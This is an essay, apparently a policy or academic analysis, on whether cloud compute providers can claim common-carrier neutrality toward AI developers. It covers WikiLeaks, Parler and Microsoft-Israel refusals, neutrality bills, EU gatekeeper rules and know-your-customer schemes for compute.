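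Wendel's objection is subtler. Freedman would let the public question a lawyer's choice of client, but would shield every lawful tactic from moral criticism once the lawyer has taken the case. He defends that shield by pointing to what the legal system as a whole achieves, such as protecting individual dignity and getting at the truth. Wendel finds it odd that the same reasons should not also protect the choice of client. He relies on the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between justifying a practice and justifying a move within it. A batter may argue that baseball would be a better game with four strikes, but he can't have a fourth under the present rules. Wendel argues that critics of a lawyer's clients should likewise usually direct their complaint at the legal system. He would leave lawyers a little moral discretion as a safety valve, and he thinks a cab-rank principle underlies the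 American rules, which state that representing a client does not endorse the client's views.

Even this does not settle the question for lawyers. Wendel has since written a book, *Canceling Lawyers* (2024), and the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Accountability, Conscience, and Dissent in the Legal Profession* acknowledges that the tradition of representing unpopular clients does not fully protect lawyers from criticism.

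Freedman's side has a much stronger case when the argument is applied to compute providers. Brown's worry about fair trials has no counterpart when a cloud company explains why it rents a cluster to a particular developer. The company might have to protect trade secrets, but it could give its reasons without revealing any. Wendel's defense needs a practice whose rules require members to ignore the merits of their customers, and which does enough good to justify ignoring them. The legal system is arguably such a practice. The compute market has no such rule, and providers tell customers in their contracts that merits count.

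Although American lawyers may refuse clients on moral grounds, Wendel finds little sign that repugnant clients go without counsel. The accused in the Oklahoma City case and a Ku Klux Klan leader all found able lawyers, and far more people go without a lawyer because they lack money than because they lack virtue. The great exception was the South in the 1950s and 1960s, when almost all white lawyers refused civil rights plaintiffs. Refusals do little harm when there are many sellers who disagree with one another, but a great deal when all the sellers share a prejudice. Providers might find this evidence useful, since compute has few large sellers. Several American writers argue that the last lawyer in town must take a client whom everyone else has refused, and a developer that all three big clouds had turned away could make a similar appeal. None of this excuses a provider that accepts a customer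 others would also have accepted.

### What providers have actually refused

So far the objection has assumed that providers really do choose, and their contracts let them. In early 2021, AWS's acceptable-use policy prohibited "illegal, harmful, or offensive" use, and its definition of forbidden content included anything "otherwise objectionable". Microsoft (2025) bans any use of its cloud and AI services that inflicts harm on people or organizations, and its AI Code of Conduct also requires customers to keep humans overseeing their AI systems. Policies like these let the provider decide what counts as harm, and three cases show providers doing so.

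On December 1, 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing leaked US diplomatic cables. AFP's *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010) reported that Amazon cited two of its terms, which required customers to control the rights to what they stored and barred content that would injure anyone. Amazon said WikiLeaks plainly did not own the documents and could not have carefully redacted 250,000 of them. It denied acting under government pressure, although a senator had publicly urged companies to drop the site. The refusal had little practical effect because WikiLeaks moved to other hosts. The site went offline for several hours only when a different company withdrew its domain name.

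Amazon said at the time that it rents out servers on a self-service basis and "does not pre-screen its customers". This is probably the closest a cloud company comes to operating like a carrier, and it holds for customers who sign up with a credit card. But Amazon based its conclusion about the redactions on the number of documents, before any court had considered the matter. In *Anderson*, by contrast, the judges treated a complaint as only an accusation, even though a letter from the welfare authorities supported it.

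AWS cut off the social network Parler in January 2021, a few days after the attack on the US Capitol. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), AWS said it had complained for weeks about violent posts, and Parler admitted to a backlog of some 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. On January 9 AWS gave notice that Parler could not comply with its terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety", and it suspended the service the following night. Parler sued the next morning, claiming among other things that AWS had broken its contract. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service while the case went on, and she rejected any suggestion that the public interest favored making it host such content. Although this was an early ruling that did not dismiss Parler's claims,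 it is hard to imagine a judge writing that about a telephone company.

Parler fared much worse than WikiLeaks had. On the day of the ruling, it still relied on a Russian-owned service for a bare-bones website, according to Rosenblatt's (2021) *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*.

In September 2025, Microsoft switched off some services for the Israeli military intelligence unit that had reportedly been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had applied that principle in every country for more than two decades. The refusal was narrow, and Microsoft's work on Israel's cybersecurity continued. Smith also stated the premise of the objection, that Microsoft is not a government and "like every company, we decide what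 products and services to offer". Two years earlier, in the weeks after the October 7 attacks, Microsoft had given the Israeli government emergency help beyond its contracts, approving some requests and denying others. In choosing among those requests, Microsoft exercised the case-by-case judgment that the D.C. Circuit said a common carrier does not exercise.

Microsoft's refusal may have changed little. The Guardian reported that the Israeli military unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the newspaper's first story in August, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote to Google and Amazon about their human rights commitments and got no substantive answer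 from either.

These cases show that providers can refuse customers and sometimes do, but they are weaker evidence that a provider would refuse a frontier developer. None of the three customers was training a frontier model, and cutting off WikiLeaks or Parler cost Amazon very little money. A cloud company would lose far more by dropping a developer that spends billions with it, especially one in which it owns a stake. But reluctance to lose revenue doesn't excuse a cloud company any more than it excuses any other seller.

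The excuse that the customer would have gone elsewhere is weaker for large AI training runs than in these cases. WikiLeaks did move within days, and the Israeli unit apparently meant to, but a website or an archive of recordings is fairly easy to move. Few companies can spare the many thousands of linked chips that a large training run needs, so a refusal in the middle of a run could delay a frontier developer considerably. The excuse is stronger when a developer has contracts with several clouds, as OpenAI now does, but a seller who relies on it still concedes that the sale needed an excuse.

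### Binding oneself to serve

A provider might answer that it can voluntarily give up its freedom to refuse customers. Suppose a cloud company announces that it will rent to every lawful customer on published terms, and does so even when that is unpopular. This rule has some value because customers can plan around it, small developers need not fear that a rival has influence over the provider, and the company can cite it to a politician who wants a customer removed. Like the cab-rank rule, it could also stop people from inferring the company's views from the customers it serves, if everyone knows that it accepts every lawful customer.

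The reply has merit, but a rule the company imposed on itself excuses less than a legal duty does. The company wrote the rule, knew roughly whom it would let in, and can repeal it at any time. A man who has vowed to lend his car to anyone who asks can't cite the vow after lending it to a drunk, because we would ask why he made no exception for drunks. A general policy of open access may well suit ordinary computing, but applying it to the few customers who could do damage on a very large scale needs a separate defense.

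No big provider has a rule of serving every customer regardless of conduct. Once a company has cut off one customer for objectionable conduct, observers can compare that decision with its decision to keep another, and the company can no longer say that serving a customer implies no judgment of them.

### Contracts that run for years

Providers have a more practical reply, which is that large deals for AI compute commit both sides for years. A cloud company that ended such a contract without cause would owe damages, perhaps enormous ones, so it may not be free to leave by the time a developer's conduct looks alarming.

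A contract may well oblige a provider to keep serving a particular customer. But in the Parler dispute, the contract did not prevent AWS from ending service. Parler cited a clause that gave a customer 30 days to remedy a breach before AWS could end the agreement. AWS cited the next clause, which allowed it to end the agreement immediately if it had grounds to suspend service, and a breach of its policies was one of those grounds. Judge Rothstein thought AWS likely to win. A provider that drafts terms like these can hardly claim that its contract forces it to continue. A frontier developer has more bargaining power than Parler had and may insist on firmer promises, in which case the provider has agreed to give up some of its freedom to refuse, presumably for a good price.

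Railroads and cloud companies also owe their duties to different parties. A railroad owes service to the public, including shippers it has never dealt with and would rather avoid. That duty exists before any contract, and the railroad cannot bargain its way out of it. A cloud company owes its contractual duty to one customer, which can release it at any time. The duty exists only because the company agreed to it, at a time when it was as free as any other seller to refuse.

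Lawyers are in much the same position. An American lawyer may decline a client, but a court can order a lawyer who has taken a case to stay on it. Freedman applied the moral question to the decision to accept a client, because that is when the lawyer is free to refuse. On that view, a provider bound by a contract must justify having signed it, including the terms it accepted. For instance, it could have asked for a right to suspend service if the developer abandoned its safety commitments. If it asked and was refused, or if nobody could have foreseen the danger, the contract fairly explains why it did not leave at once. It could still have broken the contract and paid damages, and some harms are serious enough that a decent company would do so.

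### Lawful customers

Providers can also object that the examples prove less than they seem to, because carriers never had to serve unlawful uses. A company that cuts off criminals is therefore not passing moral judgment on anyone. It could refuse every unlawful use and still call itself neutral, as long as it served all lawful ones.

That would be a coherent policy, and closer to the telephone company's position than what the big cloud providers do now, but they have not followed it. In all three cases, the provider acted without waiting for a court to find that its customer had broken the law, and relied on its own terms, which prohibit much more than illegal conduct. Amazon told WikiLeaks's defenders that controversial data on its servers was "perfectly fine", but explained why it would not accept WikiLeaks's data. Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance applies even when the customer's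 own government permits it.

A provider could narrow its policies to match the law, but it would still be free to turn lawful customers away, and the objection is about that freedom. The law also covers only some of what people fear from advanced AI. Depending on the laws where it works, a developer can train a model with careless security or hardly any testing without breaking any rule. Demjanjuk had a right to a lawyer, and Tigar broke no rule by representing him, but Freedman still asked Tigar for his reasons.

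## Proposals to give cloud providers a legal duty to serve

Cloud companies cannot use the common carrier's excuse while they remain free to refuse customers. Several American scholars and advocates have proposed limiting that freedom by making neutrality a legal obligation. A provider under such a law could truthfully say it had no choice about some sales, but the proposals so far would still let it refuse many others.

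### Treating cloud computing like electricity

Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the fullest academic case for a legal duty to serve. The two law professors worry that the handful of firms controlling the chips and data centers that everyone else's AI depends on can use their market power to overcharge customers, copy customers' products or favor their own. They think rules written in advance work better here than antitrust suits, which come after the harm, and they take those rules from the law of railroads, telephones and power companies. Cloud companies would become utilities selling computing capacity as a commodity open to all kinds of uses, "like electricity".

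Structural separation, which limits the lines of business a firm may enter, would keep cloud companies out of the layers above them, such as AI models. Nondiscrimination rules would require them to accept all comers, with limited exceptions, at uniform public prices. Narechania and Sitaraman think separation is easier to enforce. A regulator can see whether a company owns a forbidden business, but catching discrimination requires audits or complaints from customers, who may be afraid to offend their supplier. Separation alone is not enough, because a cloud company with no AI business could still pick its customers or charge some of them prohibitive prices. Narechania and Sitaraman would also consider requiring chip designers and manufacturers to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. They suggest a government-run cloud as a supplement or an alternative to these rules.

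This argument does not imply that an open cloud should escape blame. The same article suggests, as an example, that if the concern is bad actors, holding cloud providers liable for downstream uses could force them to screen their customers, though a footnote warns that such duties might keep new firms out of the market. But a provider that had to accept every customer and was also liable for what those customers did would be open to a suit either way, which is the bind the telegraph privilege was meant to prevent. A proposal that combines both rules has to specify which customers a provider may turn away.

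### Ramzanali's draft bill

Ramzanali turned these ideas into a draft statute, the Competitive and Secure CLOUD Act, which he attached to his 2025 blueprint. The act would cover companies of any size that sell infrastructure or platform services, but not those that run data centers only for themselves, as Meta does.

As he summarizes it, the neutrality rule would prohibit providers from discriminating in access, price or quality among similarly situated customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use" of their services. The draft statute omits that phrase and forbids discrimination among similarly situated users. A provider that turned away a criminal could still argue that criminals and honest customers are not similarly situated. A court would probably agree, but it would have to infer an exception for unlawful use.

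The draft also does not require providers to accept everyone. A cloud company could refuse all developers that lack adequate security, because it would be treating similar customers alike. The rule is therefore closer to a ban on favoritism than to a railroad's duty to serve. It would protect frontier developers least, because they are so few and their contracts so individual that a provider could often claim that no two of them are similarly situated.

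More specific provisions would bar a provider from offering volume discounts or free credits, charging customers for moving their data out, using customers' confidential information to compete with them, or giving its affiliates priority when supply is short. The provider would have to post its prices, priority rules and policies on denying service where the public can easily find them. The requirement to post denial policies implies that providers would still refuse some customers, but would have to give their grounds in advance.

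The same bill would order the Commerce Department to finish a know-your-customer rule, proposed in 2024, that would require infrastructure providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department's proposal would also have made providers report certain large AI training runs. Ramzanali would delete that requirement, citing civil society groups that thought it unworkable and unsupported by proven risks.

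### Refusing a rival and refusing a danger

Supporters of neutrality mostly worry about providers cutting off rivals, and their favorite example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool ran by default on an Anthropic model. In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was cutting off access to some of its models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic cofounder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic sold a competing coding tool, and OpenAI never completed the purchase.

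Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) use this story in *AI Neutrality* to argue for a neutrality rule for companies that sell access to AI models. Their rule would have barred Anthropic from cutting Windsurf off, charging it more or slowing its service for such a reason. Anthropic could still sell faster service at a higher price to anyone who wanted it.

Their draft is more explicit than the cloud bill about whom a provider may refuse. It would not require a company to serve anyone under the control of a foreign adversary, anyone on a US sanctions or export-control list, or anyone the federal government has listed as a security or law enforcement risk. They also intend an exception for stopping fraud, illegal activity and security breaches, but read literally, the drafted clause would excuse companies from preventing these things. In their discussion, they call refusing terrorists and criminal groups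 legitimate.

Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025), in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, come closer to defending neutrality about use. They would put cloud companies under the state commissions that already oversee electricity, starting with rules on price transparency, nondiscrimination and interoperability. They compare secret discounts for AI partners to the rebates of up to 50 percent that railroads gave Standard Oil. They also object to Amazon's suspension of Parler, and to Google and Amazon blocking a technique that the messaging app Signal used to get past censors in Egypt and three Gulf states. They argue that private companies should not make such decisions on their own. Vogels similarly thought the choice wasn't Amazon's to make, but Nie and colleagues also propose a public body to make it.

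Neutrality rules like these would give a provider only part of the excuse it wants. If they forbade it to drop a developer for competing with its own models, nobody could fairly blame it for keeping that developer as a customer. But it could not cite them to justify serving a customer it knew was breaking the law, because they would have let it refuse.

### Who would decide whether a training run is reasonable

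The hard cases are projects that are lawful but dangerous. Suppose a developer with poor security asks to rent a cluster for a model more capable than any now in use, and no statute forbids the project. The cloud company would have to decide whether this is a "reasonable" use, without the century or more of rulings that guide railroads on a similar question.

Ramzanali's draft does not say who should judge whether a model is safe to train. The provider would decide first, through its published policy on denying service. The Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could then challenge that policy, but they know more about how firms exclude competitors than about judging whether a model is safe. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has technical expertise, but the draft gives it only the job of sorting cloud products into categories.

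The draft's provision for private lawsuits would give a provider a strong financial reason to accept a developer it was unsure about, unless general liability law made accepting the developer equally risky. A developer that proved it had been harmed by illegal discrimination could recover three times its losses plus legal fees, and the losses from a delayed frontier model could be enormous. A person harmed by the finished model would gain no new claim, because serving the developer would not violate the act.

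Congress could fix this by protecting refusals made in good faith under a published safety policy, or by having an agency set conditions for very large training runs. The first option would leave most of the judgment, and so much of the responsibility, with the cloud company. The second would move the judgment to the government, and a provider that met the agency's conditions would have a much stronger claim to the carrier's excuse. The draft bill includes neither option, which is understandable because it is about competition.

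### Why equal treatment may require separation

A rule of equal prices has an old weakness when the seller is also one of the customers, because raising the price for everyone can hurt only the seller's rivals. Suppose a cloud company charges its own AI lab and an outside developer $2 for an hour on a chip, and each uses 10 million hours. If the company raises the price to $3, each pays $10 million more, but the lab's money goes to another division of the same company.

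Railroads that owned coal mines could do the same with freight rates. Congress responded with the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads from carrying goods, other than timber, in which they had a stake. The Supreme Court weakened the ban in *United States v. Delaware & Hudson Co.* (1909), holding that a railroad could still carry coal belonging to a genuinely separate company whose shares it owned. Ramzanali's draft would give cloud companies a year to get out of any business that develops or sells AI models. It tries to avoid the railroad loophole by counting an investment as a forbidden interest if the investment brought access to competitively sensitive information or influence over strategy.

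That definition could cover some very large investments. By 2025, Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI, and Amazon had put billions into Anthropic. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet had also paid at least $2.25 billion for its 14 percent of Anthropic. In November 2025, according to Ramzanali and Rajan, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. The ban would also cover the clouds' in-house models, such as Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini.

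A partial stake creates a weaker version of the coal railroad's conflict. A company that owns 14 percent of a developer loses about 14 cents of every dollar it overcharges that developer, and nothing when it overcharges a developer it has no share in. It also profits when the developer succeeds, which weakens its claim to be a neutral carrier. Separating cloud providers from developers would strengthen the providers' neutrality defense in this respect, and would make their safety refusals more believable by removing a competitive motive for refusing.

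Ramzanali's rules would not end integration, however. He acknowledges that they would not stop an AI developer from building data centers for its own use. The largest developers could then avoid the neutral clouds and their screening.

### The economic case against a duty to serve

Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, doubt that the market needs rules this broad. They wrote the paper for CERRE, a European think tank, with support from Amazon, Microsoft and others, though the views are their own. They see diverse AI developers attracting plenty of investment, and entry costs falling as more developers adapt existing open models instead of training new ones. Smaller cloud companies may also gain business as work shifts from giant training runs toward adapting and running models. They think the big clouds have so far helped competition on balance by funding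 and supplying small developers, and that regulators should look for specific, well-documented problems.

The paper concedes that the three big clouds appear to win an even larger share of AI developers' business than of cloud business in general. Its optimism about smaller clouds also depends on a move away from very large training runs, which matter most here. The paper is a reasonable argument against regulating the whole cloud market like electricity, but it is less reassuring about compute for frontier AI.

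A second objection is that these rules could discourage companies from building data centers. A data center is easier to finance when a developer has promised to spend billions in it, and developers make such promises partly to get a discount. Ramzanali would ban the discount. Electric utilities can accept regulated prices because regulators generally let them recover construction costs from their customers, but his draft gives cloud companies no such assurance. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that rules can also encourage investment. Internet applications flourished while regulators kept the companies that carried the traffic from discriminating, and venture capitalists avoid startups that a dominant platform could easily crush. Both effects are plausible, so a neutrality rule might well lead to somewhat fewer data centers and somewhat more developers competing to use them.

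The hardest problem for a duty to serve is allocating scarce chips. Telegraph companies could send messages in the order they arrived because each took only a few minutes, but a frontier training run can occupy thousands of linked chips for months, and in a strict queue everyone behind it waits. Dividing chips equally could leave no one with enough to train a large model. A single price that rises until demand matches supply treats everyone alike but favors the developers with the most money.

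Ramzanali's draft would let a provider ration capacity however it liked, so long as it did not favor its affiliates and published its priorities. That is probably as much as a statute can sensibly do, but it lets providers easily refuse customers by saying they are sold out. Anthropic's spokesperson gave a similar reason in the Windsurf case, saying the company was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". When chips are short, a provider would still choose most of its large customers and have to answer for those choices.

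### Where the proposals stand in 2026

The United States has not adopted any of these rules for clouds or AI models. Ramzanali and Wheeler's *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (May 2026) was still urging Congress and state legislatures to act. Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted net neutrality rules in 2015. Courts later rejected the 2024 version, which is a good reason to want a clear statute this time.

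The European Union has moved faster under its Digital Markets Act, which places special obligations on very large platforms designated as "gatekeepers". In June 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that AWS and Microsoft's Azure should be gatekeepers. Neither met the act's thresholds for users and revenue (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026), but they are the two largest clouds in the EU. The Commission also cited the cost of switching providers and the growing influence of AI tools on companies' choice of cloud, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (*欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*). By early October it had drafted a decision to designate both in November, according to Stan (*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, 2026). The companies would then have six months to comply.

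Designation would bar a cloud provider from favoring its own services and tying products together, but would not impose a general duty to serve. The act's requirement of fair and nondiscriminatory access terms covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. The Commission has also decided not to extend the act to generative AI services, Ramzanali and Wheeler note, so a gatekeeper's cloud would face obligations that an AI model would not. Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026) linked the June decision to the EU's wish to depend less on American technology, a further motive that has little to do with neutrality.

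### How electric utilities treat very large customers

Supporters of these proposals favor the comparison to electric utilities, which have a duty to serve. A utility can't turn away a data center in its territory just because the utility dislikes what the computers are doing.

Data centers have strained this duty because a single one can use as much power as a city. Nie and colleagues warn that household bills could rise by up to 25 percent in areas with many data centers, such as northern Virginia. Regulators have mostly kept the duty and added conditions for the largest customers.

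Texas set conditions for connecting large electricity customers in Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025 and applies to new customers that want 75 megawatts or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for the first study of their connection, show that they control the site, and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state, because developers often apply in several places for one project. Customers connected after 2025 must also let the utility cut their power in a grid emergency. In October 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider national rules for customers above 20 megawatts that connect to the interstate grid. Under his proposal, they would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they cause, and those willing to reduce their use on request would get a faster review.

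Cloud regulators could borrow this arrangement. A cloud company would have to serve ordinary customers on standard terms. For training runs above a certain size, a public body would set extra conditions that applied to every developer. A provider could then refuse a developer that failed the conditions without appearing biased, and could fairly say it had to accept one that met them.

The electricity rules, though, address a danger that the load itself creates. A utility can work out a customer's effect on the grid from its megawatts, without knowing what the customer uses the power for. But the number of chips in a training run is only a rough guide to the finished model's abilities, so conditions based on size alone would burden some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones.

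## The case for screening a small number of known customers

Conditions based only on the size of a training run treat every developer of that size alike. Another approach starts with who the developer is. Its supporters think a compute provider resembles a bank more than a telephone company. A bank can generally turn customers away, deals with the same ones for years and sees their transactions. American law therefore requires it to identify its customers and report signs of crime. A bank that never asked where a deposit came from could not defend itself by saying that it treated all deposits alike.

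The contrast with carriers is less sharp than this suggests. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that airlines must keep passenger records, verify identities and sometimes deny boarding, and that some governments make communications companies retain records of their customers' activities. Airlines are common carriers, so a duty to serve can coexist with a duty to check. Banks go further because they must judge how risky a customer is and keep monitoring them afterward. In exchange, US law protects banks from lawsuits over the suspicions they report, whereas the telephone company's protection did not depend on inspecting anything.

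### A know-your-customer rule for computing power

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed adapting banks' know-your-customer rules to cloud companies. Such rules require a business to verify who its customers are and, in some versions, to keep records or report high-risk activity. Under the proposal, a cloud company would collect a large customer's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the customer or owns at least a quarter of it. The cloud company would check these against government registries and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would then watch for changes in use, keep records, and report any customer that matched a government-defined "high-risk" profile. A new unit in the US Commerce Department would run the scheme and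 could order a provider to pause or stop service.

The checks would apply only to customers whose total computing operations exceed a threshold. A provider can estimate this total from its bills because it charges by the chip-hour. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second at full speed performs 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for nearly four months. Real chips run below full speed, so this method overstates a customer's use, which is safer than understating it.

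Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. Only a handful of models had reached that level, and GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so anyone the rule covered could afford the paperwork. They expected most customers to fall far below the threshold or well above it. A provider could set alerts at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off a customer that reached it without completing the checks. Orders of that size usually go through a sales team, and they thought cloud companies might already be running similar checks to make sure they got paid.

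They also thought rented computing was better suited to controls than chip sales, because a government can't recall a chip after export. So they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds, which they thought would reduce American market share and push China toward its own hardware. They preferred to watch the large users and restrict the dangerous ones.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

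Heim, Egan and colleagues broadened the idea in March 2024. They argued that compute providers have ethical responsibilities as well as potential legal ones, and assigned them four roles. As securers, providers would protect models and data from theft and attack. As record keepers, they would keep high-level information about who uses how much compute, which would help investigators after an accident. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of what customers report about their work, such as whether a training run has crossed a legal threshold. As enforcers, they would restrict or withdraw compute from customers who break the rules. Reporting to the government when the law requires it is a related but separate function.

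These roles conflict with neutrality to very different degrees. Any telephone company could guard its equipment and keep billing records while carrying every call. Verification is harder to reconcile with the claim that a provider cannot know what its customers do, and a provider that enforces rules no longer serves everyone. The paper makes this easier to accept by having regulators write the rules, so the provider acts like an airline checking passports and not on its own preferences. Without such rules, a cloud company can still verify and keep records, but it can enforce only its own terms of service.

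The paper makes stronger claims about what providers can see than many providers have. Billing data and basic technical data about the hardware would probably let a cloud company distinguish a large training run from ordinary use and measure its size. They would not show what data a developer trained on or whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. To learn that, the company would need direct access to the customer's code and data, or new "confidential computing" services that let a customer prove a fact about its work without revealing the rest.

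### What Washington did with the idea

Both papers are early, and parts of them are out of date. They relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, or on an order President Trump signed in 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, based on both orders, would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and report their large training runs. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order still supported identity checks, but Commerce had not finished the rule when Ramzanali drafted his cloud bill later that year. Heim and colleagues hoped a domestic scheme would follow that also covered American developers, but no such rule was proposed.

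Lawmakers have since concentrated on China. Export controls limited sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but did not generally stop those companies from renting the same chips in Malaysia or elsewhere. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of American technology when that use might seriously endanger national security or foreign policy, according to *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) by the law firm Baker McKenzie. After an earlier version stalled in the Senate, the House passed this one on January 12, 2026, but a Senate companion had not received a vote by the end of July. Another law firm, Freshfields, gave it a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill, in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The act names no countries or products and would leave those choices to the department.

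*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. This is gentler than the approach to banks, for which reporting is mandatory.

The Commerce Department then acted without waiting for Congress. Its Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to export rules, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, narrows that position by regulating the chips. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them within or between foreign countries, needs a license if they know the chips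 are going to a data center that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chip exporters, overseas data centers and foreign chip factories must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their indirect ownership. This extends the beneficial-owner check used in banking to computing, though only for this purpose.

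The threshold for "significant" is far lower than the one in the early proposals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a third firm's guide, gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, introduced in 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit. At full speed, those chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which Biden's order required developers to report a model. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to apply for and obtain a license. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

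Because the rule screens customers by nationality, it requires nothing of a cloud company in Virginia that rents a cluster to a careless American developer. The United States still has no general requirement that cloud companies identify their largest AI customers.

### How few the customers are

Egan and Heim claimed that their scheme would affect only a small number of customers at a small number of providers. On the customer side, the evidence since then mostly supports them. Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and CoreWeave's two largest customers together accounted for 77 percent, according to the prospectus for its 2025 share sale. Two direct customers made up 39 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that it had $625 billion of contracted future business from commercial customers, about 45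 percent of it from OpenAI. Oracle reportedly agreed in 2025 to sell OpenAI some $300 billion of computing over about five years. Amazon signed a $38 billion agreement with OpenAI in November 2025 and expanded it by $100 billion in February 2026.

A company that signs a contract of this size knows who the other party is, so the big clouds would learn almost nothing new from identity checks on their best-known customers. The checks would be more useful when an unfamiliar company with unexplained money asks for thousands of chips.

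The number of models above a fixed threshold has grown much faster than the number of companies training them. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, perhaps half the amount used for GPT-4. Egan and Heim's handful had become dozens in under two years, but the same developers recur in such counts because each releases several models. The number of developers is what matters for a know-your-customer rule, since one check can cover all of a developer's runs for a while.

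### What the checks would cost

Some illustrative numbers show how much the cost of screening depends on the number of customers. If a telephone company had to check 100 million subscribers at $50 each, it would spend $5 billion, nearly all of it on people making ordinary calls. If cloud companies had to check 20 frontier customers at $1 million each, enough for lawyers, ownership research and perhaps a visit, they would spend $20 million. With contracts averaging $5 billion, that is 0.02 percent of the contracts' value. Even at ten times that cost, the checks would be too small an expense to make anyone cancel a data center.

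Complying with financial-crime rules is expensive for banks mostly because they handle so many accounts and payments. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022, so critics of the rules have some reason to complain about the burden.

The calculation shows that cost is a poor excuse for not checking customers, though it is a good one for a telephone company, which could hardly investigate all of its subscribers. But the calculation doesn't show that the checks would work. A careful developer and a reckless one may have the same kind of incorporation papers, respectable directors and open sources of funding. In that case, both would pass a thorough check of those things, however much it cost.

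### Ways around the check

Once banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, people began splitting deposits into smaller ones to avoid the reports. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime. A developer could similarly divide a project among several cloud companies so that each saw only a part below the threshold.

Training a large model works best on one cluster whose chips exchange data constantly, so splitting a single run among unconnected companies slows it down. This helps the regulator only partly, because experiments, data preparation and other development work are much easier to divide. Egan and Heim note that the total computing used to develop a model may be two to four times what the final training run takes, so much of the work could go unseen. The November rule counts an operator's linked data centers together, which stops the operator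 from avoiding the rule by dividing its computing among buildings but does not reveal a customer who rents from three operators.

The obvious remedy is for providers to share customer information. This may violate antitrust law when the providers are competitors, although US authorities have said that sharing warnings about cyberattacks is generally acceptable. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without revealing the rest. It works best when a customer gives both companies the same name, so a shell company would defeat it. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal requirement for companies to disclose their real owners, due to begin in January 2024, would help expose shell companies. However, in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

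Resale causes similar trouble even when nobody is dishonest. A cloud company may rent from another cloud company, and a startup may rent from a reseller whose name is the only one on the original contract. Even at the top of the market, much of the capacity that Microsoft bought from CoreWeave reportedly served OpenAI, and many of Nvidia's direct customers assemble servers for other companies. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate anyone who sublets a large cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises chip sellers to treat it as a warning sign if a cloud company cannot confirm that its users are not based in China, and to check the age and ownership of new customers. An exporter can ask such questions one step down the chain, but by the third step it depends on other people's honesty and record-keeping.

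Smaller customers are a greater problem because the threshold excludes them by design. Egan and Heim concede that some specialized models already raised concerns about chemical weapons without needing much compute, and they leave those models to other safeguards. A know-your-customer rule for frontier developers does not cover someone who rents a few chips for an afternoon to run a model another company published.

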